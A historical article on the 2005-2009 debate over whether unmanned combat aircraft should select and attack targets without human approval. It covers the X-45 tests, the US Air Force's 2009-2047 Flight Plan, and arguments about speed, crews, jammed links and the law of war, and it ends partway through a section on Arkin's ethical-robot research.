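# Autonomous Combat Aircraft and the Decision to Kill: The Debate of 2005 to 2009

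## Unmanned combat aircraft and the decision to fire before 2009

An unmanned combat aircraft carries weapons but no crew. Those that fought in Afghanistan and Iraq in the 2000s, chiefly the American Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, were remotely piloted. A crew on the ground flew them over a radio or satellite link and decided when to fire. During the same years, the US Air Force and Navy tested jets that could fly most of a combat mission by themselves, and military planners began to write about aircraft that would be autonomous weapons, selecting and attacking targets without further human action once someone had activated them. Between 2005 and 2009, engineers, officers, philosophers and campaigners argued in public about whether a machine should ever decide to kill.

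The US Defense Department invested about $3.6 billion in unmanned aircraft in the ten years before the attacks of September 2001 and planned to invest nearly $24 billion in the ten years after, according to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. It owned about 250 of the larger kinds in early 2006 and wanted 1,400 by 2015. Most of the fleet carried only cameras and other sensors. But in the defence act for fiscal year 2001, Congress had already set a goal that a third of the force for striking deep in enemy territory should be unmanned by 2010.

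### One attack, step by step

The six steps of an attack from the air are finding a target, identifying it, tracking it, deciding to attack, releasing the weapon, and assessing the result. With the Predator and Reaper, people did most of these steps.

*The Legal and Moral Challenges Facing the 21st Century Air Commander*, an essay by Royal Air Force wing commander Andy Myers, describes how two crews shared each flight of an unmanned combat aircraft. One crew, in a cabin at an airfield near the war, handled take-off and landing. In between, a second crew, usually in the United States, controlled the aircraft, its sensors and its weapons by satellite. For the Reaper, this second crew consisted of a pilot and a sensor operator.

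The sensor operator searched with cameras and a radar that could pick out moving vehicles, or turned the camera to a place someone else had reported. People had to identify what the camera showed, so the crew studied the video, as did staff in the war zone who received the same pictures. Automatic target recognition, software that classifies objects in sensor data as targets or non-targets, was still mostly a forecast. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005), the Pentagon's 25-year plan for these aircraft, predicted that software able to recognise large numbers of military vehicles would arrive between 2005 and 2010.

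Tracking could last for hours. An autopilot held the aircraft in its orbit while the sensor operator kept the camera on the right car or house. Someone then had to decide whether to fire. The crew took its tasks from an air operations centre in the Middle East, and Myers notes that in such a centre a lawyer sits close to the chief of combat operations. The Office of the Secretary of Defense listed the delay in getting permission among the problems of the two wars, because a Predator could not go after other moving targets while its crew waited for clearance.

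The pilot released the weapon. In a fighter, release begins with the master arm switch, a physical switch in the cockpit. An unmanned aircraft needs software to do the same job over a data link, and a munitions safety board worried about how to make a weapon safe again if the link failed. After launch, the missile steered itself to a spot of laser light that the sensor operator held on the target. The crew then used the same camera to inspect the damage and reported what they saw. Computers handled the steady flying and guided the missile.

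Automation could also enter at an earlier stage, where it is harder to notice. Myers imagines a British strike on a rebel leader in Uzbekistan in 2020. An intelligence aircraft picks up a voice, which an algorithm rates as 80% certain to be the leader's. The system cues a space-based radar, which finds two armoured personnel carriers near the spot, and vehicle-recognition software marks the first as the likely source. Another aircraft then detects a phone that the leader used within the last two hours, with an 80% probability that the leader has it. Myers puts the chance that the leader is in the first vehicle at only 32%, and remarks that people would intuitively put it far higher.

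The intuition has some merit. If the 0.5 stands for the choice between two vehicles, multiplying 0.8 by 0.5 by 0.8 gives 0.32, the chance that every link in the chain is correct. But two independent clues to the same person should strengthen each other. Suppose the odds that the leader is in the convoy start out even, and each clue alone would raise them to four to one. Together the clues raise them to sixteen to one, or about 94%, and a blind guess between the two vehicles then has about a 47% chance of being right. The figure on the commander's screen could therefore be 32% or 47%, depending on a formula that a programmer chose years before. A commander who approves such a strike does make the decision, but bases it on several smaller decisions that software has already made.

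Three phrases describe a person's role in an attack. With a person *in the loop*, no attack happens until that person approves it. The Reaper worked this way, and so would Long Gun, a missile that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA was planning in 2005. Long Gun would fly to an area and search for targets with its own sensor, then wait for an operator to confirm the target and approve the attack. With a person *on the loop*, the machine attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it, as when a warship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision. *Out of the loop* means that nobody can intervene. Israel's Harpy, a small drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it, is an example. The phrases apply only to the attack, so an aircraft can navigate for hours without human help and still have a person in the loop for every shot.

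### The two legal rules

Two rules of the law of war apply to the decision to fire, whether a person or a machine makes it. Both are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts both rules as binding customary law.

Distinction, which many writers of the period call discrimination, is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. On 14 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, the pilot of an F-16 fighter mistook a convoy of Kosovar Albanian refugees at Djakovica for a Serbian military column. The attacks that followed killed about 70 civilians and injured about 100. Myers blames the minimum height NATO commanders had imposed to protect their aircrews, and thinks a pilot flying lower would probably not have made the mistake. An unmanned aircraft has no crew to protect, so it could have flown lower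 to inspect the convoy.

Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. In Myers's imagined strike in Uzbekistan, the armoured vehicle is a military object and the rebel commander is a lawful target, so the attack can pass the test of distinction. But up to 15 civilians may have died around the vehicle. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for excessive harm. Whether the strike was lawful depends on what the attackers could foresee when they fired and on how much the commander's death was worth to the campaign.

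Commanders also issue rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how force may be used and are often stricter than the law. In 2005, the Office of the Secretary of Defense listed these rules first among the challenges for unmanned strike aircraft, because they might require a human operator to step in. The second challenge was attacking advanced air defences and fleeting targets, either through a person outside the aircraft or through an "as yet unperfected automatic targeting and engagement process".

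Myers concluded that nothing about unmanned combat aircraft is illegal in itself. Myers thought the open legal questions were how much autonomy to permit and how far to automate the choice of targets.

### Three uses of the word "autonomous"

Much confusion in the debate came from the word "autonomous". Engineers often used it for an aircraft that could fly a route by itself. Global Hawk, an unarmed reconnaissance jet, did this from take-off until it stopped after landing, and it raised no question about killing anyone.

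Others used "autonomous" for weapons that home on a target a person has already chosen, such as a bomb that steers to a set of satellite coordinates. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer robots* (2007), counts cruise missiles, torpedoes, reconnaissance robots and unmanned aircraft as "autonomous weapon systems" already in service. By such a broad definition, armed forces had been using autonomous weapons for decades.

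The debate of 2005 to 2009 was about autonomy in a narrower sense, software that chooses the target. Press reports and company statements switched between this sense and the other two. Boeing (2004) announced that its test aircraft had shown how "an autonomous unmanned combat aircraft can respond to human direction", which makes sense only if autonomy means flying. A year later, in the Los Angeles Times' *Autonomous Unmanned Boeing Jets ‘Attack’ Targets*, the company's test director said that two such aircraft had demonstrated an "autonomous attack capability". The Air Force Test Center's *The X-45A Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Made its First Flight* describes the same flight and adds that a pilot on the ground gave consent before the attack, which the newspaper did not mention.

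British officials later defined autonomy very narrowly. The campaign group Drone Wars UK's *New MoD document recognises legal, ethical and moral issues* reports that in a 2011 paper the Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand a situation as well as a human does. The ministry conceded that companies used the word more loosely. By its standard, no autonomous weapon existed or was likely to exist soon. An aircraft that picked out and bombed vehicles by a fixed program would have counted as merely automated.

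### The X-45, the X-47A and J-UCAS

Two experimental jet designs made the question practical. Boeing built the X-45A with DARPA and the Air Force. The first X-45A flew on 22 May 2002, and a second flew that November. Northrop Grumman built the X-47A Pegasus for the Navy, which wanted an aircraft that could work from carriers. The Pentagon's test office recorded in *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle* that on its first flight, on 23 February 2003, the X-47A reached 3,300 feet, flew through a series of waypoints by itself and landed within 20 feet of the planned spot.

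In June 2003 the Pentagon merged the two efforts into one programme, the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS), whose office began work in October under DARPA's lead. The plan was for fourteen aircraft, a two-year assessment from 2007, and a decision by 2010 on what the services should buy. The main mission was suppression of enemy air defences, which means destroying or jamming radars and missile launchers so that other aircraft can get through. The danger to crews made this an obvious job for an unmanned aircraft. Radars were also convenient targets for the designers because a working radar, unlike a rifleman, can be detected by the signal it emits.

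The X-45A tests show which tasks the designers gave to software. In March 2004 the aircraft dropped an unguided dummy bomb. According to Davis's Air Force report on that flight, *X-45A successfully releases inert weapon*, the crew also checked whether the aircraft could send a radar image to the ground operator in time, which was necessary in practice for a person to confirm a target. On 18 April 2004 an X-45A dropped a satellite-guided dummy bomb from 35,000 feet that hit within a few feet of its target. According to DARPA's *J-UCAS X-45A Destroys Target* (2004), the operator gave three commands: target confirmation, arm, and cleared to release. The aircraft flew the attack manoeuvres, worked out when it was in range, opened the bay doors and released the bomb. That August one pilot controlled two X-45As in flight for the first time.

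The most ambitious flight came on 10 August 2005. Boeing (2005) describes two aircraft on a simulated mission against radars and missile launchers in a test area of 30 by 60 miles. Their software calculated the best route, and the pilot on the ground approved the plan. When a simulated threat appeared without warning, the aircraft took evasive action. The software then compared their positions, weapons and fuel to determine which should attack. The pilot authorised the attack, and the aircraft simulated the weapons release.

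StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2005), a news digest from two days later, reports instead that the aircraft planned and carried out the attack on their own, while a pilot monitored them and could have interrupted at any time. That would put the pilot on the loop, whereas Boeing's account puts the pilot in the loop. Boeing's admission that the pilot had to authorise the attack deserves more weight, because the company ran the test and had a strong commercial reason to play up what its aircraft could do alone.

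Even if StrategyPage's account is right, the test provides little evidence about whether software could distinguish military targets from civilians. Planners had identified the mission's main targets beforehand, the surprise threat was simulated, and the range held no refugees or farm trucks that the software could have mistaken for targets. The X-45A showed that a computer could manage the flying and teamwork of an attack and leave the pilot with a short list of approvals. No one used the aircraft to test whether a computer could also take over those approvals.

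The programme ended before it got there. On 12 January 2006, *Killer Drone, Dead; New Bomber Lives* (2006), a report on Military.com, relayed news that the Pentagon had cancelled it in favour of a new long-range bomber. The Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon's four-yearly statement of strategy, made this official a few weeks later. GAO's account attributes the programme's troubles to funding cuts, changes of leadership and shifting goals, and does not mention doubts about machines that kill. The review still supported unmanned attack. In *Unmanned Combat Air Systems*, the Pentagon official Dyke Weatherington (2006) told an industry audience that the review set a goal for about 45% of the future long-range strike force to fly without crews. The Navy continued its half of the work, and GAO later recorded a plan to demonstrate an unmanned combat aircraft on a carrier in 2013.

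### The discussion from 2005 to 2009

British defence planners predicted significant debate about "the acceptability of machines potentially choosing to take human lives" in a Ministry of Defence paper on strategic trends, which Myers quotes, but they gave no date. For some years the discussion stayed within separate professions. Roboticists wrote technical reports and philosophers wrote papers, and few of them had met an officer who ran air strikes.

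The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, brought several of these groups together for a one-day event on 27 February 2008. According to RUSI's *The Ethics and Legal Implications of Unmanned Vehicles*, speakers covered the state of military robotics, the international and British law that might apply to it, and the loopholes in that law. Round tables then debated who is responsible when an unmanned system injures or kills someone, how such systems affect civilians and friendly, enemy and neutral forces, and when an autonomous system might be more ethical than the alternative.

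That last question came from Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack unless coded legal and mission rules permitted it. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, took the other side. In *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008), the university's announcement of the talk, Sharkey called current robots "dumb machines with very limited sensing capability" that could guarantee neither distinction nor proportionality. A participant wrote up the day in *Guns don't kill people, robots do* for the British Computer Society, which had helped to start the project. The participant was struck that experts from the different sides had never before discussed the subject in any detail.

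RUSI followed the event with a paper by Elizabeth Quintana, its head of military technology. The blogger sjponeill, in *Ethics and Legal Implications of Military Unmanned Vehicles*, called the paper a compilation of conference material and doubted that the people behind it had talked much to those who operate unmanned aircraft. In the blogger's experience, operators were already having robust discussions of these issues.

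The main public events of these years ran as follows.

- 4 February 2005: Two X-45As attack simulated targets in California, and the aerospace analyst Richard Aboulafia asks in the Los Angeles Times who would be accountable for a misfire.
- 4 August 2005: The Pentagon releases its roadmap to 2030, a forecast of "near-sentient robots" in the words of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?*
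- 10 August 2005: The X-45As complete their final combat demonstration.
- February 2006: The Quadrennial Defense Review ends J-UCAS as a joint programme.
- 2007: Sparrow's *Killer robots* asks whom to hold responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.
- 2007: Arkin issues a long technical report, which Schneier, in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, brings to a wider readership, on how to design a robot capable of the ethical use of lethal force.
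- December 2007: The Defense Department publishes a roadmap for unmanned systems of all kinds and proposes to spend about $4 billion, according to a news report that CounterVortex's *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"* reproduces.
- 27 February 2008: RUSI holds its event in Whitehall.
- July 2009: The US Air Force releases its Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047, dated May, which looks ahead to aircraft that decide to attack.
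- August 2009: Sharkey calls for an international debate and, as TechRadar's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots* reports, tells experts in London that a robot able to tell friend from foe is at least 50 years away.
- September 2009: Sharkey, Sparrow and two colleagues found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

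## The military case for letting aircraft decide to attack

Officers and planners who wanted aircraft to choose their own targets argued mainly from practical problems. People decide more slowly than computers, an enemy can jam or cut the radio link to a remotely piloted aircraft, and a large fleet needs many crews. Strong air defences make these problems worse, because they leave less time to react and usually come with jammers. These are good reasons to automate flying, but they do not necessarily justify automating weapons release, and military writers did not always distinguish between the two.

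### Statements from 2005

In February 2005, ten days after two X-45As attacked simulated targets in California, Guetlein (2005), an Air Force major at the Naval War College, finished *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a paper that made the case with little hedging. Guetlein assumed that the technology already existed and considered what a commander could do with it. Guetlein objected to the American insistence on "eyes on target" and on two identifications of every target before an attack, and argued that as battles sped up, the person in the loop would become the weakest link in the "kill chain", the military name for the six steps of an attack. Air Force doctrine did not then allow autonomous weapons release. Guetlein wanted the services to change that gradually, as commanders came to trust the machines, and the United States to lead the international discussion before others wrote rules that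 would restrict the technology.

The paper gave only its writer's personal views. Two days later, the New York Times quoted a more official source, Gordon Johnson, in *A New Model Army Soldier Rolls Closer to the Battlefield* (Weiner, 2005). Johnson led robotics work at Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that developed ways for the American services to fight together. He said the lawyers saw "no prohibitions" against letting robots make life-or-death decisions.

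This was correct about treaties, and Guetlein had also found no international law against autonomous weapons. But the law of war mostly regulates attacks without naming the machines that carry them out, so the lack of a ban does very little to establish whether a particular strike is legal.

People had asked what would happen if a robot destroyed a school bus instead of a tank parked nearby. Johnson answered that the military would not let robots make such a decision "until we are confident they can make it". That is a serious condition, but Johnson did not say who would have to be confident, or after what tests.

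Johnson's model was an infantry soldier, who is told how to recognise the enemy and what to do next, and then acts alone within limits. Johnson called this "supervised autonomy" and expected robots to manage many infantry missions by 2015. According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications, an earlier report by Johnson's team, "Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop", suggested that networked autonomous robots might be the norm by 2025, although Johnson denied that they would replace people on the battlefield.

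The comparison with soldiers overstated what robots could do at the time. Unlike those robots, a recruit already knows what a school bus is. In March 2004, fifteen robot vehicles set off on a 142-mile race across the Mojave Desert for a $1 million Pentagon prize, and Weiner recounts that all of them crashed or failed within four hours. Robert Finkelstein, who ran a robotics company and supported the programme, told the Pentagon that developing a robot able to fight like a soldier might take until 2035.

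### What the Flight Plan forecast

Four years later, the idea appeared in a plan signed by the head of the US Air Force. *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) describes how the service might look by its hundredth anniversary. Most of the plan's 82 pages concern pilot training, satellite bandwidth, maintenance and careers. Decisions to attack take up about a page, in section 4.6, "Path to Autonomy".

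The Air Force's argument starts from the OODA loop, which describes combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster forces the other to respond to a situation that has already changed. The Air Force predicted that by 2047 computers could complete the cycle in microseconds or nanoseconds. Sensing a threat and responding would then be practically one event, so the loop would become what the planners called a "perceive and act" vector. People would increasingly be on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". Advances in artificial intelligence would let aircraft make combat decisions within legal and policy limits "without necessarily requiring human input".

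The US Air Force planned to do this in stages. First, it would use existing autopilots to let one pilot handle several aircraft on simple flights, with a person still in the loop. It expected this to cut the number of operators needed for flights between the base and the mission area by up to 40%. Next, standard interfaces would let firms other than the original manufacturer improve an aircraft's software. Between 2015 and 2025, unmanned aircraft would learn to share airspace with civil traffic and fly in formation. Automatic target engagement would come in the final stage, from 2025 to 2047, along with swarms, hypersonic flight and automatic repairs.

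The planners distinguished automation, in which an aircraft follows decision rules that programmers wrote beforehand, from full autonomy, in which it could also learn. They acknowledged how far existing software fell short. Target recognition in 2009 usually compared sensor data with stored templates of military equipment. It became slower and harder as the variety of targets and surroundings grew, and enemies would look for ways to fool it.

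Two ideas in the plan would change what the person does. A *loyal wingman* is an unmanned aircraft that accompanies a crewed one to carry extra weapons for it or help it attack air defences. A *swarm* is a group of unmanned aircraft that share a radio network, avoid one another, detect possible targets and assign the best-placed member to each task, while one operator watches them all in a virtual display. Human approval is fairly easy to keep for a wingman, because the person who approves can sit in a nearby cockpit, but much harder for a swarm, because its operator cannot study the pictures from every aircraft.

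The Air Force planned to introduce the aircraft in generations. The first medium-sized model, the MQ-Ma, was due by about 2020. It would take off and land by itself, and later also fly to its patrol area by itself, and would serve as a simple loyal wingman. The MQ-Mb would add attacks on air defences and would fly in swarms "at the command of a single pilot". The MQ-Mc would defend against enemy aircraft and missiles and carry out strategic attacks. A parallel series of large aircraft would start with surveillance, then take on cargo and refuelling, and finally bombing. The Air Force did not specify whether a person or software would release the weapons on any of these aircraft.

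### What had to be settled first

Section 4.6 devotes as much space to conditions as to forecasts. Before anyone authorised a machine to make lethal decisions, political and military leaders would have to settle whether it is appropriate for machines to have this ability, in what circumstances to use it, who is responsible for mistakes, and what limits to set. The plan allows for the leaders to decide against it, since the next passage begins "Assuming the decision is reached to allow some degree of autonomy", and a later one on targeting software opens similarly.

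If aircraft were allowed to decide to attack, commanders would still set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of one, much as they issue rules of engagement to their troops. Guetlein gave the example of an aircraft ordered to destroy anything that matches its description of a tank. Over a desert known to be empty of civilians and friendly forces, the commander could let it attack on a fairly low probability of a correct match. Over a city, the commander would require a high probability and little expected damage to civilians, and an aircraft that could not meet those thresholds would hold fire or ask permission. If the commander sets the threshold too high, the enemy gains an advantage, and if it is too low, the aircraft attacks the wrong things. Guetlein preferred not to use such weapons against targets with both military and civilian uses, because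 weighing those uses is too complicated.

The last condition was that people would monitor the aircraft during the mission and could override it or change its level of autonomy "instantaneously". This is hard to reconcile with the forecast that the aircraft would decide in microseconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react even to a simple signal, and in that time a machine could complete 250,000 one-microsecond cycles. The supervisor could call off the rest of a mission but could not stop a particular shot. If the aircraft decided more slowly, the override would be more useful, but the argument that autonomy was needed would be weaker.

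The US Air Force also wanted the ethical discussion to happen early, so that policy would guide development "rather than allowing the development to take its own path". Timing matters because engineers have to design an override, a record of decisions or a limit on targets into an aircraft from the start, and because refusing autonomy becomes expensive once a service has bought the fleet and cut the crews. The Air Force warned that some uses, such as nuclear strike, might become technically possible before the safeguards for them were ready.

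In the plan's calendar, "near term" meant fiscal years 2009 and 2010, at least fifteen years before automatic target engagement. Yet none of the nineteen items on its list of immediate actions concerns the legal or ethical questions, though most have deadlines and some are as minor as guidance on logistics reviews. A section of the headquarters staff was responsible for getting the nuclear questions answered, but no office was responsible for the rest.

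### The plan in the news

Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047*, a short post on a technology site, quotes the sentence about combat decisions and mentions that people could override the aircraft, but it omits the condition that leaders first resolve the legal and ethical questions. It also tells readers that the Air Force "plans to have these dudes operational by 2047", although the Air Force had only forecast what technology might allow if leaders agreed.

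The US Air Force's own publicity, by contrast, played down autonomous attack. *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009), its release of 15 July, singles out one pilot's control of several aircraft as a revolutionary change and does not mention aircraft that decide to attack. Gilmore's *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*, written for the Pentagon's news service, covers the press conference on 23 July, where General William Fraser assured reporters that airmen were "involved in every step of the process", which was true of the Predator and Reaper. Lieutenant General David Deptula, the officer in charge of Air Force intelligence and surveillance, compared unmanned aircraft to crewed ones in the 1920s and thought they were a long way from replacing fighters. Colonel Eric Mathewson, who directed the task force behind the plan, described its contents as "concepts and possibilities".

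Engadget reported the most controversial part of the plan but gave readers the wrong idea of its status, and the press release left it out. People who knew the Air Force well also understood it to be part of the plan. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009), the retired fighter pilot Michael Isherwood wrote that the plan envisaged unmanned wingmen carrying out "autonomous tasks such as employing air-to-air or air-to-ground weapons" deep inside enemy air defences.

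Even in its last stage, which it calls "full autonomy", the plan lets a human change the aircraft's level of autonomy. The phrase can suggest otherwise, and some later readers went further than the text. Harris, in *Out of the Loop*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, concluded that people would be out of the loop by mid-century, when the plan took full effect.

### Speed

The argument from speed is strongest when the enemy is automated too. The US Air Force called the perceive-and-act idea critical to countering adversaries who were seeking to automate their own unmanned aircraft. If a hostile swarm can pick its targets in a fraction of a second, a defender who waits for a person to approve each shot will lose. Navies already accepted this reasoning for shipboard guns that fire at incoming missiles. The argument applies most directly to defence against missiles and enemy aircraft, but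 the medium-sized aircraft were to take on those missions only in their last generation.

The existing fleet was weak in combat with other aircraft. Isherwood recalls that in December 2002 a Predator fired an air-to-air missile at an Iraqi MiG-25 fighter, and the MiG shot the Predator down. But the Predator, a propeller aircraft with a top speed of about 120 knots, would probably have lost however fast it made decisions.

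In attacks on ground targets, the decision to strike rarely takes most of the time. Deptula's favourite example was the killing of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Two F-16s needed six minutes to deliver the bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but Predators had flown 6,000 hours, or 250 days, to track Zarqawi down. An aircraft that made the final decision in a microsecond would have saved only a few minutes.

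Guetlein hoped to shorten the kill chain from hours to minutes and eventually to seconds, and named four sources of the gain. The aircraft could wait near the likely battlefield, swap sensors to suit the mission, and stay in the air for a long time. Their computers could also estimate the effects of a blast on nearby buildings and people, which took human planners many hours. A remotely piloted aircraft can have all four capabilities. Its software can calculate the expected civilian deaths and show the result to an officer, who then decides, so removing the officer saves only the time spent on that decision.

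A delay in attacking sometimes matters, because a missile launcher may drive out of a tunnel, fire and disappear within minutes. In the wars of the 2000s, though, much of the delay came from crews waiting for permission from higher up, as the Office of the Secretary of Defense complained in 2005. A commander can shorten that wait by letting the crew decide, without giving that decision to the aircraft.

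### Crews

In 2009 the most immediate problem was a shortage of people. The Air Force aimed to keep 50 Predators and Reapers on patrol around the clock by 2011 and was about 100 pilots short for its larger unmanned aircraft. The Flight Plan puts the number of people needed for the whole unmanned force at nearly 15,000.

The first remedy was multi-aircraft control. Each aircraft had its own pilot and sensor operator, even during the several hours a day it could spend flying to and from its patrol area. The Air Force wanted one pilot and four sensor operators to handle up to four aircraft during uneventful flying. This would cut the crew for four aircraft from eight people to five, or by 37.5%, close to the "up to 40%" in section 4.6. *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that trials were already under way at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

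Mathewson extended the calculation in *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*, the slides from the July press conference. Fifty patrols needed 570 pilots, ten for each patrol and another 70 for aircraft in transit. Multi-aircraft control would halve the number per patrol and remove the transit pilots, leaving 250. If half of the patrols then ran automatically, 150 would be enough. The slide lists the saving as 64%, but a fall from 570 to 150 is 74%. Mathewson gave no date for automating half of the patrols.

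The slides compare this to a harbour. A conventional port needs four operators for each crane, while an automated one needs one operator for six cranes, which makes each operator 24 times as productive. However, harbour cranes work in a closed yard, move containers whose positions are already known, and face no opponent trying to deceive them.

Of the 150 pilots, 25 would monitor the 25 automated patrols. According to the same slide, keeping one seat occupied day and night takes ten pilots, so only two or three monitors would be on duty at any moment, each watching about ten aircraft. That might be acceptable while the aircraft circle and film, even though people are poor at catching rare faults in machines that usually work.

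None of these savings depends on software releasing a weapon. When one aircraft finds something to attack, a pilot can take it over and leave the others on autopilot. Attacks are a small part of flying time, so staffing only the attacks costs much less than staffing every flight throughout. But when many aircraft need a decision at once, as in a swarm attack on an air defence network, the number of people available to approve attacks limits how many aircraft can fight. The Navy engineer John Canning also complained about this limit when the rule was one operator per armed machine. A service can train more people for the peak, accept fewer simultaneous attacks, or give up individual approval. Only the last option requires autonomous weapons, and it appeals mainly because it is cheaper.

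In *The Legal and Moral Problems of Autonomous Strike Aircraft*, a USNI News article, Majumdar (2014) adds a saving that does depend on removing the pilots. Pilots have to fly regularly to keep their skills, but software needs no practice, so a navy could buy only the aircraft it needs at sea plus some spares, and leave most of them parked in peacetime.

Pilots were a small part of the workforce. The Flight Plan lists about 1,650 of them, against 5,300 people to process and analyse what the aircraft collected and 5,500 to maintain the aircraft. Deptula told Harris that a single Predator or Reaper patrol took about 180 people, a large share of them analysts. An air force that wants to reduce staffing therefore has more reason to automate video analysis, including the identification of targets, than weapons release. The Air Force did ask its laboratories for software to analyse the video. A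 person would still approve each attack, but increasingly on the basis of what the software had picked out.

### Lost links and strong air defences

The hardest argument to answer is that remotely controlled aircraft depend on communications an enemy could disrupt. In 2009, Predators and Reapers used unencrypted links, largely through commercial satellites and in a frequency band where aircraft control had low priority. This worked because the enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan had little ability to jam the links. The US Air Force acknowledged that there was "never a 100 percent guarantee" even with the best network, and that an enemy could jam the weak satellite signals the aircraft used to determine their position.

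A war against China or Russia would be different. Majumdar writes that American planners feared Chinese missiles might force aircraft carriers in the western Pacific to stay more than 1,000 nautical miles from the coast. Long-range radars and missiles would threaten even stealthy crewed aircraft. An unmanned bomber could fly the distance without risking a crew, but Chinese forces would attack its communication links with jammers, cyber-attacks and anti-satellite weapons. A recently retired Navy official conceded that full autonomy, including releasing weapons without prior human consent, might be the only effective way to operate such an aircraft there.

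The argument is that the enemy can cut the link, so the aircraft must be able to fly without it, and therefore must also be able to attack without it. General Deptula, one of the officers who presented the Flight Plan, accepted the case for autonomous flight but not for autonomous attack. He told Harris that an adversary "can interrupt the links" and that one way around this was an autonomous aircraft, of which Global Hawk was an early example. But on sending an aircraft off to bomb and asking it afterwards what it had hit, he said, "We're not ready today, and may never be".

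The simplest option for an aircraft that loses its link is to go home, or to fly to a place where the link works again. This avoids any unapproved attack, but it lets an enemy with a good jammer turn back a whole raid without firing a shot. That is a nuisance for patrols over a weak enemy, but it could defeat the purpose of having aircraft meant to break through the defences of a major power.

A second option is to attack only targets that a person approved before take-off. Majumdar compares this with a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a ship's crew programs with the location of a bunker or factory and that flies there by itself after launch. An unmanned aircraft could bomb the same bunker with the same effect and then return. Software would fly the aircraft, but it is not an autonomous weapon by the definition used here because people would have selected the target.

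Targets approved before take-off can be out of date by the time of the attack, however. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, crews received new targets after take-off on only 20% of occasions in the Gulf War of 1991 and 43% in Kosovo in 1999, but more than 90% of aircrews did so in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. An aircraft limited to its original list would have missed most of these new targets. The figures come from wars in which the communication links worked, and commanders redirected aircraft partly because they could. In the first nights of a war with a major power, many targets would probably be fixed, such as airfields, bunkers and radar stations. Even so, civilians may enter a building between the approval and the attack, and that interval is longer if an aircraft can wait in the air for a day.

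The two safer options can both fail against mobile air defences. A battery of S-400s, long-range Russian anti-aircraft missiles carried on trucks, may switch on its radar where nobody expected it. If the aircraft has lost its link and the battery was not on the target list, the aircraft must either flee or attack on its own.

Engineers had already built weapons that came close to this. Northrop's Tacit Rainbow, a missile that the Pentagon cancelled in 1991, searched an assigned area for radars, much as Israel's Harpy does. Lockheed Martin's later Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, also abandoned, scanned an area with a laser, compared what it found with stored shapes, and attacked the target with the highest priority. With such weapons, a person approves a type of target, a place and a period of time, and software selects the particular object. They are autonomous, but much more limited than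 a machine that decides for itself what is worth attacking.

Majumdar would begin with such targets: missile sites deep behind the lines, tank columns on an open battlefield, and warships at sea, where there are few civilians. Counter-insurgency and attacks close to friendly troops would come later. Majumdar also argues that a pilot adds less than people suppose. In an F-22 or F-35 fighter, a computer combines the sensor data and labels a distant aircraft as hostile, friendly or unknown, and the pilot depends entirely on that label. This argument is strong for combat beyond visual range but weaker for targets on the ground, where, as Majumdar grants, camouflage and errors in location make identification harder.

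There were also ways to keep aircraft in contact with a person who could approve attacks. The Flight Plan includes work on protected satellites, relays on high-altitude airships, and short-range links that are hard to detect. In a formation, only one aircraft might need a link to the ground for parts of the flight. A pilot flying nearby could give approval to a loyal wingman, a type of aircraft the Air Force went on to order in the 2020s. That puts a crew back in danger, which unmanned aircraft were supposed to avoid. Some officers thought this was a good thing. Daniel Leaf, a retired lieutenant general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a mix of crewed and unmanned aircraft "ensures we will have a human stake in the lethal business of war".

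The lost link also undermines one of the plan's own safeguards. Section 4.6 requires that people keep the ability to override the aircraft, but a supervisor on the loop needs a working connection to do so, just as an operator in the loop does. If an aircraft attacks because it can no longer reach anyone, it breaks that condition. The US Air Force did not discuss this conflict. Just before the plan moves to its middle stage, however, it recommends keeping crewed aircraft alongside unmanned ones, so that the service could still threaten strategic targets if it lacked reliable links or "the political will to use autonomous strikes".

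## The case that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers

Officers who wanted aircraft to choose their own targets mostly cited speed, staffing and jammed radio links. Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, pointed instead to soldiers who kill civilians, as some do out of fear, anger or revenge. He thought engineers could eventually build machines that would kill fewer civilians. The machines would still make mistakes, he argued, but using them would save lives if they broke the law less often than soldiers did.

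The US Army paid for the research. Arkin had raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting and was surprised that nobody laughed. He proposed a three-year project in 2006 and received $300,000, far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants, according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM.

Arkin and Moshkina distinguished two kinds of armed robot in *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, an early paper from the project. The first is an extension of a soldier, who makes every decision to kill, and they thought ordinary military ethics covered it. The second makes those decisions during a mission without human approval. They called the ethics of this second kind unclear and focused their work on it.

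### Why a machine might behave better

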